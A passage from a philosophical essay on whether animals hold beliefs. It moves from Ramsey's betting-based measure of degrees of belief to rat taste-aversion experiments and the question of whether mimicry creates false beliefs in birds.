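Comparing two choices by the same bird works better. Suppose it expects the same illness from boldly striped caterpillars as from faintly striped ones, but starts to eat the faint ones when a meal is worth 2 and the bold ones only when a meal is worth 6. Then it gives three times as high odds of poison to the bold ones. We still don't know whether those odds are 3 to 10 for the bold ones and 1 to 10 for the faint ones, or 30 to 1 and 10 to 1.

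To put a number on the belief, we would need to know the harm. We might feed the chicken grain that makes it equally ill one time in four, and see how hungry it has to be to eat it. But this gives us the harm only if the chicken expects illness one time in four, which is the kind of belief we were trying to measure.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" gives a way to start without knowing either the beliefs or the values. Braithwaite published it after Ramsey's death, in *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931). In the essay, Ramsey asks what it could mean to believe something to a degree of, say, 2/3.

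Ramsey thought it plainly false that stronger beliefs come with stronger feelings of conviction, because nobody feels strongly about the things they take for granted. Feelings would also give us the wrong kind of scale. We could only measure them by counting just noticeable differences, and we have no reason to think that the step from 1/3 to 1/2 in degree of belief contains as many of these as the equal step from 2/3 to 5/6.

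Ramsey instead took the degree of a belief to be a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". This is a disposition, so it may never show in the person's behaviour. Ramsey compared belief to an electric current. A wire connecting zinc and copper plates in acid deflects a nearby magnetic needle, and physicists used the deflection to measure the current when they could only guess what a current was.

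The traditional way to measure someone's belief is to offer a bet and find the worst odds they will take. Ramsey considered this basically sound but inexact. An extra pound matters less to the rich than to the poor, and some people enjoy the excitement of betting while others hate it. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but then people may not bother to think about the bet at all.

Ramsey therefore replaced money with whatever the person wants, and assumed that people choose the action with the highest expected value. He knew this assumption was not accurate psychology, but compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although we know it is false.

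The first illustration is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who could give directions. How far is it worth walking to ask? Let *r* be the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f(d)* the cost of walking a distance *d* to ask. Without asking, the traveller can expect *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. After asking, the traveller always goes the right way and gets *r* − *f(d)*. At the greatest distance the traveller would be willing to walk, these are equal, which gives

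*f(d)* = (*r* − *w*)(1 − *p*)

Suppose reaching the right place is worth 100 to a traveller and reaching the wrong one is worth 40. The traveller would walk at most 600 yards to ask the way, and the inconvenience of walking that far is 12 on the same scale. At that distance the inconvenience equals the expected gain from asking, so 12 = 60 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the traveller's degree of belief that the road is the right one. This makes *p* 0.8. A more confident traveller would not walk as far.

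This is a neat way to measure confidence, but like the hunger test it relies on values that we have simply assumed. Ramsey then showed how to find the values too, from choices alone:

1. Find a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Ramsey called such a proposition "ethically neutral", although it has nothing to do with morals. It means that two possible worlds that differ only in whether the proposition is true are equally good in that person's eyes. "This coin will land heads" usually qualifies.
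2. Check that the person believes it to degree 1/2. Take someone who prefers cider to beer, and offer them either cider on heads and beer on tails, or beer on heads and cider on tails. If they thought heads more likely, they would want the cider on heads. If they don't mind which offer they get, their degree of belief in heads is 1/2.
3. Use the coin to compare values. Offer either α on heads and δ on tails, or β on heads and γ on tails, where the Greek letters stand for outcomes. If the person is indifferent, then α + δ = β + γ, because heads and tails count equally. So α is better than β by exactly as much as γ is better than δ. Repeating this with other outcomes builds up a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer.
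4. Use the scale to measure any other belief. Find outcomes such that the person is indifferent between α for certain and a gamble that gives β if *p* is true and γ if it is false.

The second step is the clever one, because it finds a belief of degree 1/2 without putting a number on the drinks. In the fourth step, the person's degree of belief in *p* is

(α − γ)/(β − γ)

Suppose a naturalist suspects that striped caterpillars are poisonous, and values three outcomes at 10, 8 and 2 on their own scale. The naturalist is indifferent between getting the outcome worth 8 for certain and a gamble that gives the outcome worth 10 if the caterpillars are poisonous and the one worth 2 if they are not. The naturalist's degree of belief that the caterpillars are poisonous is then (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 3/4. With that degree of belief, the gamble's expected value is 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 2 = 8, the same as the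 certain outcome.

The chicken's choice has the same form. Refusing gives it 0 for certain, and eating is a gamble that gives −10 if the caterpillar is poisonous and 1 if it is not. If the chicken is indifferent, its degree of belief that the caterpillar is poisonous is (0 − 1)/(−10 − 1) = 1/11, as before.

The formula has to give the same answer whichever outcomes we use, or there is no single degree of belief to measure. Ramsey showed that if someone's preferences are consistent enough, their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. If they didn't, a bookmaker could sell that person a set of bets that would lose money whatever happened. Ramsey only sketched the mathematics, saying that doing more would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

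### Why a chicken cannot take the bets

The method only works if the person understands offers that depend on a condition, believes the experimenter will honour them, and has a settled preference between any two. Ramsey's outcomes are whole possible courses of the world, so he imagined an experimenter who had the power of the Almighty and could convince the subject of this. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare the subject to someone at a bank of switches who is free to turn each one on or off. The pattern of settings reveals the person's degrees of belief.

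Even then, as Liu and Price point out, the method cannot measure a person's beliefs about a choice they are making at that moment. If you offer me a prize for eating a caterpillar, my decision may show how much I want the prize, but not how likely I thought I was to eat the caterpillar. The method works only if the person can't settle the bet just by choosing.

A chicken could perhaps manage the first two steps. We could hide a worm under one of two lids and grain under the other, switch them at random, and see whether it cares which lid it gets. The fourth step is harder, because the chicken would have to know that it gets a worm if striped caterpillars are poisonous and grain if they are not. Since we can't tell it this, it could only learn from many trials in which worms went with poisonous caterpillars and grain with harmless ones. Those trials would also teach it how often the caterpillars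 are poisonous, which would change the belief we wanted to measure.

Ramsey noticed a milder form of this problem in people. Offering someone a bet may change their opinion, just as putting a charge into an electric field to measure the field can change it.

Ramsey also thought that we are always betting, in a sense. Someone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. The chicken bets in the same sense whenever it pecks at something, but we can't choose the stakes freely enough to work out its degree of belief.

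### When the prize is worth more in one case

People's choices between bets can mislead us about their beliefs even when they understand the bets. Suppose a woman thinks it 60 per cent likely that she has a serious illness. We let her choose between a bet that pays £100 if she is ill and one that pays £100 if she is well. She expects to have half as much use for the money if she is ill. If we count the value to her of £100 when well as 1, the first bet is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the second 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she bets on being well. Anyone who assumed that £100 was worth the same to her either way would wrongly conclude that she thinks she is probably well.

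Economists call this the identification problem. As Tsakas (2023) explains, choices between bets reveal beliefs only if we assume that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world. The woman's choices depend on her belief multiplied by the value of the money, so we can raise one and lower the other proportionally without changing any choice. The four birds in the table differ in the same way.

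Ramsey has an answer in principle. An endnote to the essay specifies that the outcome β must include the truth of *p*, and γ its falsity. Being ill with £100 and being well with £100 therefore count as different outcomes, and we can use the coin to place each separately on the scale. But this would require offering the woman a gamble in which a coin toss decided whether she was ill, which only Ramsey's almighty experimenter could do.

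### Different minds, same choices

Ramsey's result is an early example of what decision theorists call a representation theorem. Such theorems show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, then one set of degrees of belief and one scale of values, combined by expected value, will reproduce those preferences. (We can still choose the scale's zero and the size of its unit.) One condition is that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.

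Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that the degrees of belief the theorem assigns to a person need not be the person's real ones. We can represent a cash machine as a human teller who never gets tired, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and values but somehow keeps his own preferences. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old beliefs, because it depends only on his preferences.

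The theorem picks out one set of beliefs only because it assumes that people combine beliefs and values by expected value. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that a different rule, combined with different degrees of belief, can produce exactly the same preferences. In Zynda's example, degrees of belief run from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, and the rule for choosing compensates for the difference. This may seem as harmless as measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

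Two chickens can make the same choices about caterpillars while holding different degrees of belief. One might believe to degree 0.25 that a caterpillar is poisonous and to degree 0.75 that it is harmless, and weight each outcome by its degree of belief. The other might hold these beliefs to degrees 0.0625 and 0.5625, but be so cautious that it weights every outcome by the square root of its degree of belief, which again gives 0.25 and 0.75. The second chicken's degrees of belief don't add up to 1, so they break the laws of probability, but we could never tell this from its choices about caterpillars. We might reasonably start with the first description because it is simpler, but simplicity is weak evidence about how a chicken's mind works.

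Meacham and Weisberg also argue that people don't choose by expected value. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although they would save $10 either way. Psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which breaks one of the conditions of the theorem. Emotions also affect people's choices. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. If we went by their behaviour alone, we would greatly overestimate how dangerous they think cockroaches are, and we could easily make the same mistake about a chicken and a caterpillar.

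Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if expected value is roughly right, other theories fit people's choices better. They add that the rough truth in it, that people tend to stake more on what they believe more strongly, was already common knowledge. We could instead define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem supplies, but then we would need a reason to think that number had anything to do with belief in the ordinary sense.

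Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, is more optimistic, because most of the rival theories add something to expected value, such as an allowance for people's attitudes to risk, but keep a strong connection between how firmly someone believes *p* and how much they value a bet on it. This seems fair, and it supports using bets as a rough guide to people's beliefs. It doesn't help much with the two chickens, because they differ in exactly what we would have to add.

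### The monk who wants nothing

In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences. The monk looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest, not K2. Offering him a bet would not reveal how strongly he believes this, because he doesn't care whether he wins. Eriksson and Hájek argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account that defines degrees of belief in terms of preferences can be right.

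The monk values every outcome equally, so α − γ and β − γ are both zero. Ramsey's formula then gives zero divided by zero, which doesn't determine a degree of belief. The same would happen with a chicken that is completely indifferent to food and illness.

Elliott thinks the problem remains even if nobody is really so detached and even a monk would rather avoid pain. On standard decision theories, some people with ordinary wants will also have preferences that fit more than one set of beliefs. Ramsey's method avoids such cases only by requiring a very rich set of preferences. Chickens have far fewer preferences than people, so we should expect this problem with them even though they are nothing like monks.

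Elliott answers that the monk refutes only the view that degrees of belief are nothing more than a person's actual preferences, which Ramsey did not hold. For Ramsey, a belief is one of the causes of a preference, and its degree is how much it contributes. Russell had objected that two beliefs could hardly have different effects unless they also differed in themselves. Ramsey agreed, but thought we could measure the difference by its effects without knowing what it was, as we measure a current by its effect on a needle. The monk still has degrees of belief, but no preferences by which we could measure them, like a wire that carries a current with no needle nearby.

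Elliott distinguishes two monks with different beliefs by asking what they would prefer if they kept their beliefs but had different desires. A robot with separate compartments for beliefs and desires would have no preferences if its desires were set to nothing, whatever it believed. But if we held its beliefs fixed and went through every possible setting of its desires, we would get a range of preferences, and Elliott argues that different beliefs will plausibly give different ranges. If one monk believed *p* to degree 0.3 and the other to degree 0.6, and both wanted a prize, the first would swap a bet on *p* for something worth 0.4 of the prize, and the second would not.

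This is a good account of what degrees of belief are. It lets us use behaviour to measure them without defining them by it, and it allows that someone can have them without showing them. It doesn't tell us how to find out what a particular creature's degrees of belief are, a question Elliott explicitly leaves aside. When we make a chicken hungrier, we are trying to change its desires while leaving its beliefs alone, much as Elliott does with the robot. But we can't look inside the chicken to check that only its desires have changed. Hunger might make it less suspicious as well as more eager to eat, or make it fear illness more because it is already weak, and either would change when it starts to eat.

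The chicken's past could help us work out how strongly it believes something when its choices don't show this. Suppose one bird has had a mild stomach ache after nine striped caterpillars out of ten, and another has nearly died after one out of ten. Both may start eating the caterpillars at the same level of hunger. But given their histories, it is reasonable to think that the first strongly expects a mild illness and that the second expects a severe one less strongly.

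## Rats and people who refuse a food that preceded illness

Nobody recorded the chicken's past, but psychologists can control what a laboratory rat experiences. They let it drink something sweet, make it ill, and later offer it the drink again. The rat usually refuses. Psychologists call this learned refusal "conditioned taste aversion", and Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, estimates that there are about three thousand published reports of it.

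Such a rat fits Ramsey's description of the chicken, since it avoids the drink because of an unpleasant experience. It may now believe the drink is dangerous, or it may only have come to dislike the taste, as someone who was once sick after eating prawns can come to find them foul. This is the same choice between "poisonous" and "nasty", but in a laboratory we can vary the rat's past to see which one fits.

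The drink in these experiments is harmless, and the illness usually comes from an injection of lithium chloride. So if the rats believe the drink is dangerous, they are wrong, though the mistake is understandable.

### What rats connect with illness

The American psychologist John Garcia came to the subject by accident while looking for effects of low doses of radiation on rats. He noticed that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber but not in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the cages had glass ones, which suggested that the plastic gave the water a taste. When Garcia and colleagues flavoured the water with saccharin, the rats in the chamber drank far less of it.

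Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, then tested whether rats connect any signal with any harm. Their rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. Some of the rats then became ill from lithium or radiation, and others got an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the rats' response to the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, and the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise.

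The result can't be explained by tastes being easier to learn about than lights and noises, because then both groups would have avoided the taste more. Nor can it be explained by illness being a stronger punishment than shock, because then the ill rats would have avoided everything more. Several journals still rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled a reviewer who objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. Garcia and colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. The rats learned to avoid pellets by size when the punishment was shock and by taste when it was illness.

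The 1966 experiment had no control groups, a weakness that textbooks seldom mention. As Domjan explains, a recently ill rat might be wary of all tastes for a while, and a recently shocked rat might be jumpy about all lights and noises, even if neither had learned which event preceded which. Domjan and a student, Van Miller, found that both effects exist but soon wear off. Rats made ill by an injection were warier of a new taste 35 minutes afterwards, but not six hours afterwards.

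Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment that controlled for this wariness. Each rat licked a spout once, which produced either a flash of light or a taste of saccharin, and then got lithium, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the shocked rats got lithium and the lithium rats got a shock, so both groups had now had both. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that illness had followed or a light that shock had followed. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the taste with shock or the light with illness. One-day-old pups have had little time to learn that bad food makes them ill and floors don't, yet they too learned to avoid a taste after illness but not after shock, and a cardboard floor after shock but not after illness.

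So the rat's past alone doesn't determine what it learns. Garcia and Koelling's two groups had drunk the same bright, noisy, sweet water, and the ill rats could not have learned from the order of events that the taste mattered and the light did not. This doesn't count against their having a belief, since a person who got sick after a meal in a noisy restaurant would also suspect the food before the music. It does mean that two animals with the same experiences could end up with different beliefs if they started with different tendencies to learn.

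Rats can also connect a taste with illness that comes hours later. According to Domjan, they learn with gaps of four to six hours, which nobody has found in other kinds of learning. *Taste Aversion*, a textbook chapter, says the gap can be six hours or more. The limit depends on the procedure, since a six-hour gap prevented an aversion in some of the experiments below. One-day-old pups learned if the injection came immediately, but not if it came half an hour later.

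Even when the illness comes long after the meal, a rat could learn to avoid the food without looking back over its day and working out what made it ill. The taste would only have to leave some trace in the rat's memory for the nausea to act on. The rat might then take the taste to be dangerous, or just find it disgusting.

### Refusing a food that still tastes good

We can ask people whether a food disgusts them. For rats, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren developed a test in the 1970s based on their facial movements. They squirted tiny amounts of liquid through a tube into the front of a rat's mouth, filmed its response, and went through the film frame by frame. Rats licked rhythmically and swallowed when given sugar, but bitter quinine produced quite different movements, all of which got the liquid out of the mouth. Grill (2014) recalls in *Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren* that a rat given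 lithium after sugar reacted to the sugar exactly as other rats did to quinine.

That looks like a changed taste. But Marcia Pelchat, Grill and two colleagues showed in 1983 that rats can also avoid a food without this reaction. They gave rats a new sugary drink, followed by one of three things:

| After the sugary drink | Later drinking | Reaction to sugar in the mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium, which causes nausea | Much less than controls | Rejects it, as if bitter |
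| Lactose through a stomach tube, which upsets the lower gut | Much less than controls | Licks and swallows |
| Electric shock to the feet | Much less than controls | Licks and swallows |

All three groups avoided the sugar to about the same extent, so the experimenters could not tell from how much a rat drank whether it found the sugar disgusting.

Pelchat and Paul Rozin had found the same difference in people a year earlier. People who had felt sick or vomited after eating a food came to dislike it, while those who had suffered cramps, wind or diarrhoea still described it as tasty, though both groups ate less of it. Pelchat and Rozin called the first kind of avoidance "distaste" and the second "danger". Someone who can't digest milk may love ice cream but turn it down, and such a person clearly does believe that eating it would make them ill.

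The rats that were given lactose refused a drink they still seemed to like, so dislike can't be the reason. Fear could be, and we should consider it before crediting them with a belief. *Flavors paired with internal pain or with nausea elicit divergent types of hedonic responses* (Dwyer, Gasalla and colleagues, 2017) compared lithium with an injection of concentrated salt solution, which causes abdominal pain. The doses were chosen to reduce later drinking equally. Only the rats given lithium made the movements of rejection. The rats given salt kept still for longer when they tasted the drink, as frightened rats do. This was a fairer comparison than lithium against shock, because both harms came from an injection and were felt inside the body.

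A person can fear a food without believing it's dangerous, just as some people fear cockroaches they know are harmless. But fear is closer to that belief than disgust is, because fear is a response to something bad that may be about to happen.

Researchers disagree about how sharp the division is. The Canadian psychologist Linda Parker holds that disgust and fear are different kinds of learning, and that only nausea produces disgust. Steve Reilly and colleagues argue that pain produces a weaker dislike, too weak to show as rejection. Rats lick in bursts, with more licks per burst when a drink is sweeter, and Reilly's group found that pain also shortens the bursts. Dwyer and colleagues found this too, along with less of the licking and paw-licking that go with a pleasant taste, so pain had probably reduced the rats' liking for the drink. But pain also produced more of the fearful stillness,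 and this favours Parker, because pain should not have had that effect if it were only a weaker version of nausea.

Even when a food preceded nausea, disgust may not fully explain the refusal. Drugs that prevent nausea can stop the rejection movements without making rats drink more of the liquid. The movements also can't be much evidence of belief, because Grill and Norgren found that rats with disconnected forebrains still accepted sugar and rejected quinine.

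### Working for a drink that made them ill

We can also separate belief from liking by looking at what the rat does before it tastes the food. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sweet water, and the water then makes it ill. If the rat now believes the water is dangerous, it has a reason to stop pressing at once. If it has only come to dislike the taste, it may not find this out until it drinks again.

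In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then repeatedly gave them lithium, which made them ill, after they ate pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed less than rats that had had the same pellets and the same illness at separate times. The lever no longer delivered anything during the test, so the rats could not have been reacting to pellets they had just received. They seemed to be combining what they had learned about the lever, that it brought pellets, with what they had learned about the pellets, that they were bad. But they had eaten pellets again after first being ill, so they had already had a chance to discover that the pellets now tasted different to them.

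Bernard Balleine and Dickinson removed that chance in 1991. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) summarise the experiment in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received lithium, either immediately or after a delay too long for an aversion to form. Some then tasted the sugar solution again, away from the lever, while the rest had water. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered no solution.

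| Lithium after the sugar session | Drink before the test | Lever pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Sugar solution | Reduced |
| Immediately | Water | Not reduced |
| After a delay | Sugar solution | Not reduced |
| After a delay | Water | Not reduced |

Illness alone did not reduce the pressing. The animals also needed "an opportunity to contact the reinforcer [the sugar solution] after aversion conditioning", according to Balleine and Dickinson, who are quoted in the lecture slides *Two Kinds of Motivational State*.

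This is good evidence that the rat has no belief about danger, or at least none it could use when deciding whether to press. Slight suspicion after a single illness wouldn't explain the result, because pressing takes effort and a rat that is going to refuse the drink has no reason to work for it.

The rats were not just pressing out of habit either, though habit does produce similar behaviour. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid sugar pellets pressed as much as other rats while the lever delivered no pellets, and pressed less only once it delivered them again. But tasting the sugar solution away from the lever made Balleine and Dickinson's rats press less, which would not have happened if their pressing had been independent of what they expected to get.

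Dickinson describes a similar experience. While abroad, Dickinson tried watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards, and was mildly ill. The next day, thirsty again, Dickinson walked back to the melon stall, lost all appetite at the sight of the slices, then took a bite and found it repulsive. *Preference vs Aversion*, a lecture page, retells the story and raises the question of why someone already averse to melon would set out to get one. If Balleine and Dickinson are right, the illness had changed how melon would taste, but Dickinson had not yet found this out.

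A contrary result soon followed. Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after one of the foods. They immediately performed the action that had produced that food less often, even though they had not tasted it again. On the face of it, the rats behaved as they should if they believed the food was dangerous.

Balleine and colleagues think the difference may arise because illness directly affects only the last action before the food or drink. In the 1991 experiment, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the drink. Illness did make them push the panel less, even when they hadn't tasted the drink again. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so the lever or chain was the last thing they touched before the food.

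To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, first for water and then, in one half-hour session, for sugar solution. Half the rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Half were given lithium, which made them ill, immediately after the sugar session, and half six hours later. The next day, with no reward available, the rats given lithium immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often.

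In a second experiment, 16 new rats all got lithium immediately. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, half got 30 small drops of sugar solution and half got 30 drops of water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. When the experimenters later let the rats earn sugar, both groups stopped equally fast, so the extra taste had not simply strengthened the aversion.

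Balleine and colleagues suggest that the two actions depend on different processes. The sight of the last lever or chain has become closely linked with sugar and excites the rat, and illness removes this excitement at once. The earlier action depends on how good the rat has found the sugar to be, which it can learn only by tasting it. They also consider a simpler explanation, that illness first spoils the sugar's most noticeable features, which the rat connects mainly with the last action. They don't claim to have ruled this out.

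A rat that has been ill but has not tasted the sugar again will work towards it as keenly as before, then hesitate at the last step. If we say the rat believes the sugar is dangerous, we can explain the hesitation, but we would wrongly expect the rat to work less keenly. Solving for a belief like an unknown in simultaneous equations, as described earlier, assumes that the same belief contributes to every action it is relevant to, but whatever a single illness leaves in the rat affects only the last step.

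### Refusing a food known to be harmless

In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein gave children with cancer an unusually flavoured ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that upsets the stomach. The ice cream was harmless, like the rats' food, but some weeks later these children were less likely to choose it than children who had eaten it without such treatment or had the treatment without the ice cream. The first comparison shows that the flavour alone did not put the children off, and the second shows that the treatment alone did not put them off ice cream.

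People can develop such an aversion even when they know something else made them ill. Someone who was seasick on a rough ferry crossing, for example, may be unable to face the drink they had beforehand. Domjan, in a textbook quoted in *Preference vs Aversion*, writes that learning to avoid a food "can go against a person's own conclusions about the causes of the illness". According to the same page, researchers have studied this much less in people than in rats.

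Such a person fully fits Ramsey's description of the chicken. They avoid the drink because of an unpleasant experience, and avoiding it would be useful if it were poisonous. In Ramsey's sense, they therefore believe the drink is poisonous, although they would sincerely say it isn't if asked.

Ramsey could accept this, since he said that "belief" was ambiguous and that the chicken illustrated one sense. We could then say that the person has two conflicting beliefs, one that shows in what they drink and another in what they say. But it seems better to say that they have one belief and a dislike.

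They would still pour the drink for a guest, and would not warn a friend against it or look for an antidote after swallowing some by mistake. Only their refusal to drink it fits the belief that it's poisonous, and disgust explains that refusal just as well.

Rats can't tell us that they know the drink is harmless, and after a single illness they may have no opinion about it. But the human cases show that a past illness and a present refusal don't together establish a belief that the food is dangerous.

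### What would count as a belief

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two tests for whether an animal acts on a belief and a desire. The test for belief is whether the action depends on what the animal has learned about the action's results. If we change those results, the animal should change what it does. The test for desire is whether the animal acts less to get a result that we have made less valuable, even before the action has produced the devalued result. Psychologists call an action that passes both tests goal-directed. When a rat presses a lever for sugar, the action can pass the test for desire once the rat has found out that the sugar now tastes bad.

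An experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986 led Heyes and Dickinson to doubt the seemingly obvious explanation that an animal walks towards food because it believes this will get it something to eat. Hershberger put chicks in front of a food bowl that moved in the same direction as they did, but twice as fast. If a chick walked towards the bowl, the bowl drew further away, and if it walked away, the bowl caught up with it. A chick could eat only by walking away from the food, but the chicks kept chasing the bowl.

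So the sight of food seems to have drawn them forward whatever the result, and they probably weren't acting on a belief that walking would bring them closer to it. Pigeons do something similar when they peck at a lit disc that signals the arrival of food. *Animal emotion*, a review, describes this pecking as a conditioned feeding response to the signal, although it looks like an attempt to get food. Avoidance could work in the same way. Ramsey's chicken might back away from a striped caterpillar because the sight of it repels the bird, and keep backing away even if that brought the caterpillar closer.

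Heyes and Dickinson's first test may be too demanding, however, because it tests for a belief about what an action achieves, and an animal could lack that belief while having others. Hershberger's chicks may have correctly believed that the bowl contained food but had only one fixed way of acting on that belief. People also have trouble when their actions have reversed effects. Someone backing a car with a trailer for the first time will keep turning the wheel the wrong way, even after being told which way to turn it, but we would still say they have beliefs about the trailer.

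Chicks also do better when the task is less strange. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, chicks with no previous experience can get round a barrier by first moving away from the thing they want. So Hershberger's result does not show that chicks can never walk away from food to reach it, but it does show that we should not assume an animal believes an action will get a result just because the action usually does.

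Some philosophers have set the standard for belief much higher. Donald Davidson argued that nobody can believe there is a squirrel in a tree without endless other beliefs about squirrels and trees, and that no dog has these. Stephen Stich thought animals might have beliefs, but ones so different from ours that we could never say what they were. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reply that this reasoning would rule out much of what we say about people. No two people have exactly the same background beliefs, yet we still explain a three-year-old's behaviour by saying that the child believes an uncle is coming tomorrow. We can also have good evidence that an animal has beliefs before we can say exactly which ones.

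Their own standard looks at how flexibly an animal uses what it knows. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs*, a press release about the paper, sets it out as four criteria:

1. The animal has information about the world.
2. It can use the same information for different purposes, rather than reacting automatically.
3. The information has parts that the animal can process separately, such as what food is where, and when.
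4. It can recombine those parts in new ways, and act accordingly.

Scrub jays, North American birds in the crow family, do well on all four. They hide worms and peanuts and remember what they hid, where and when. If they get hungry within a few hours, they look for the worms, which they prefer. Once the worms have had time to go bad, they go to the peanuts instead. If another bird saw them hiding the food, they hide it again somewhere else. Rats have learned that ordinary food in one arm of a maze in the morning means chocolate in a different arm at noon.

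The paper groups its conditions into three, and adds that the animal must be able to adjust the information when it gets new evidence. It also treats belief as a matter of degree. For example, the piping plover, a shore bird, pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away from its nest. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but this only changes whether it puts on the display. Starzak and Newen therefore think that its information about predators is only slightly like a belief. Vervet monkeys use what they know about one another in many ways, but their knowledge of eagles and snakes is closely tied to particular ways of escaping. So the same animal can have something close to a belief about one subject and not about another.

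Some would say that this sets the bar too low, because even a frog is a little flexible. Starzak and Newen answer that there is no sharp line, and that a frog scores far lower than a jay. This seems sensible, but it means we can no longer expect a plain yes or no about the chicken.

By this measure, a rat that has been ill once and has not tasted the sugar again is rather like the plover. What it has learned affects only drinking and the last step before drinking. Once the rat tastes the sugar again, what it learned also affects earlier steps in the sequence. Yet rats in a maze can combine places, times and kinds of food, and can apparently form something much like a belief about where the chocolate is. So if they don't form one about poison after a single illness, that is not because they are incapable of beliefs.

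### Association and belief

Psychologists often contrast associative and rational explanations of animal behaviour. In an associative explanation, experience has linked things that occurred together, such as a taste and nausea, and the link produces the behaviour. In a rational explanation, the animal acts because of what it believes and wants. On this view, we should speak of belief only when no associative explanation is available.

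In *Rational or associative?*, Papineau and Heyes use an experiment on Japanese quail to argue that the contrast is a poor guide to research. The quail watched a trained bird press a lever with its beak or its foot. Those that saw the bird get food for it tended to press the lever in the same way, while those that saw it get nothing didn't copy it. There are two possible explanations. The obvious one is that the quail wanted food and believed that the same action would get it for them. The other is that, because quail normally feed in company, the sight of another bird eating had become rewarding in itself. A quail that was already inclined to copy would then have been rewarded for copying, without having any belief about the lever.

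Papineau and Heyes suggest a way to test this. Quail would watch pecking produce red food and stepping produce another food, then eat as much as they wanted of one of the foods. A quail that believes pecking brings red food should peck less when it is full of red food, while one that has merely acquired an urge to peck should not. However, a more elaborate associative theory also predicts less pecking. On that theory, the bird has linked pecking with red food, and having had enough of the food inhibits the action. A drop in pecking would therefore not prove the rational explanation.

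More impressive behaviour may not settle the matter either. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, a computer model that learned only by association reproduced the main patterns in two well-known planning studies, one with apes and one with ravens.

Papineau and Heyes conclude that we can still speak of animal belief when an animal learns by association. An animal that has learned this way that pressing a lever brings food carries that information, which combines with its hunger and the sight of the lever to make it press. This is much what we expect a belief to do. We can call the mechanism associative and the state it produces a belief without contradicting ourselves, just as we can describe both a person's belief and the brain cells involved in it.

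How widely an animal can use the information varies. Papineau and Heyes give the example of an animal that has linked the sight of another animal's action with the sight of the other's reward. This information would be useful to it, but is in the wrong place to affect its own actions. The rat that works for sugar it will then refuse seems to be in a similar position.

This suggests an experiment that could provide better evidence of a belief about danger. Experimenters would give rats lactose instead of lithium after the sugar solution, so that the rats avoid the solution but still lick and swallow when it is in their mouths. They would then test whether the rats stop pressing the lever for it. Tasting the sugar again would not put the rats off, because it would taste as good as ever, so a changed taste could not explain why they stopped pressing. Experimenters would still have to rule out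 fear of the lever itself, perhaps by checking that the rats went on pressing it for a different drink. A rat that stopped pressing only for the sugar would be refusing a drink it liked because of what happened last time, roughly as a person who loves ice cream but can't digest milk refuses ice cream.

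## Birds that refuse a harmless look-alike: false belief and knowledge

The rats were wrong about the sugar water because an experimenter had injected them. Birds seem to make a similar mistake in the wild. In 1862 the British naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who had studied butterflies in the Amazon, proposed that predators avoid some tasty species, now called Batesian mimics, because these look like foul-tasting ones. For decades the textbook example was the viceroy, a North American butterfly that closely resembles the monarch.

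A jay that gets sick from a monarch and later refuses a viceroy is like Ramsey's chicken, except that the insect it refuses is supposed to be harmless. If we grant for now that the refusal expresses a belief and not just disgust, we can ask whether the belief is false.

### Jays, monarchs and viceroys

Monarch caterpillars feed on milkweeds, many of which contain heart poisons called cardiac glycosides. The poisons stay in the adult butterfly and make birds vomit, but the dose depends on the plant. In *Ecological Chemistry and the Palatability Spectrum* (1968), monarchs reared on one species of plant were six times as potent at making birds vomit as those reared on another. Monarchs reared on a plant without the poisons did not make birds vomit.

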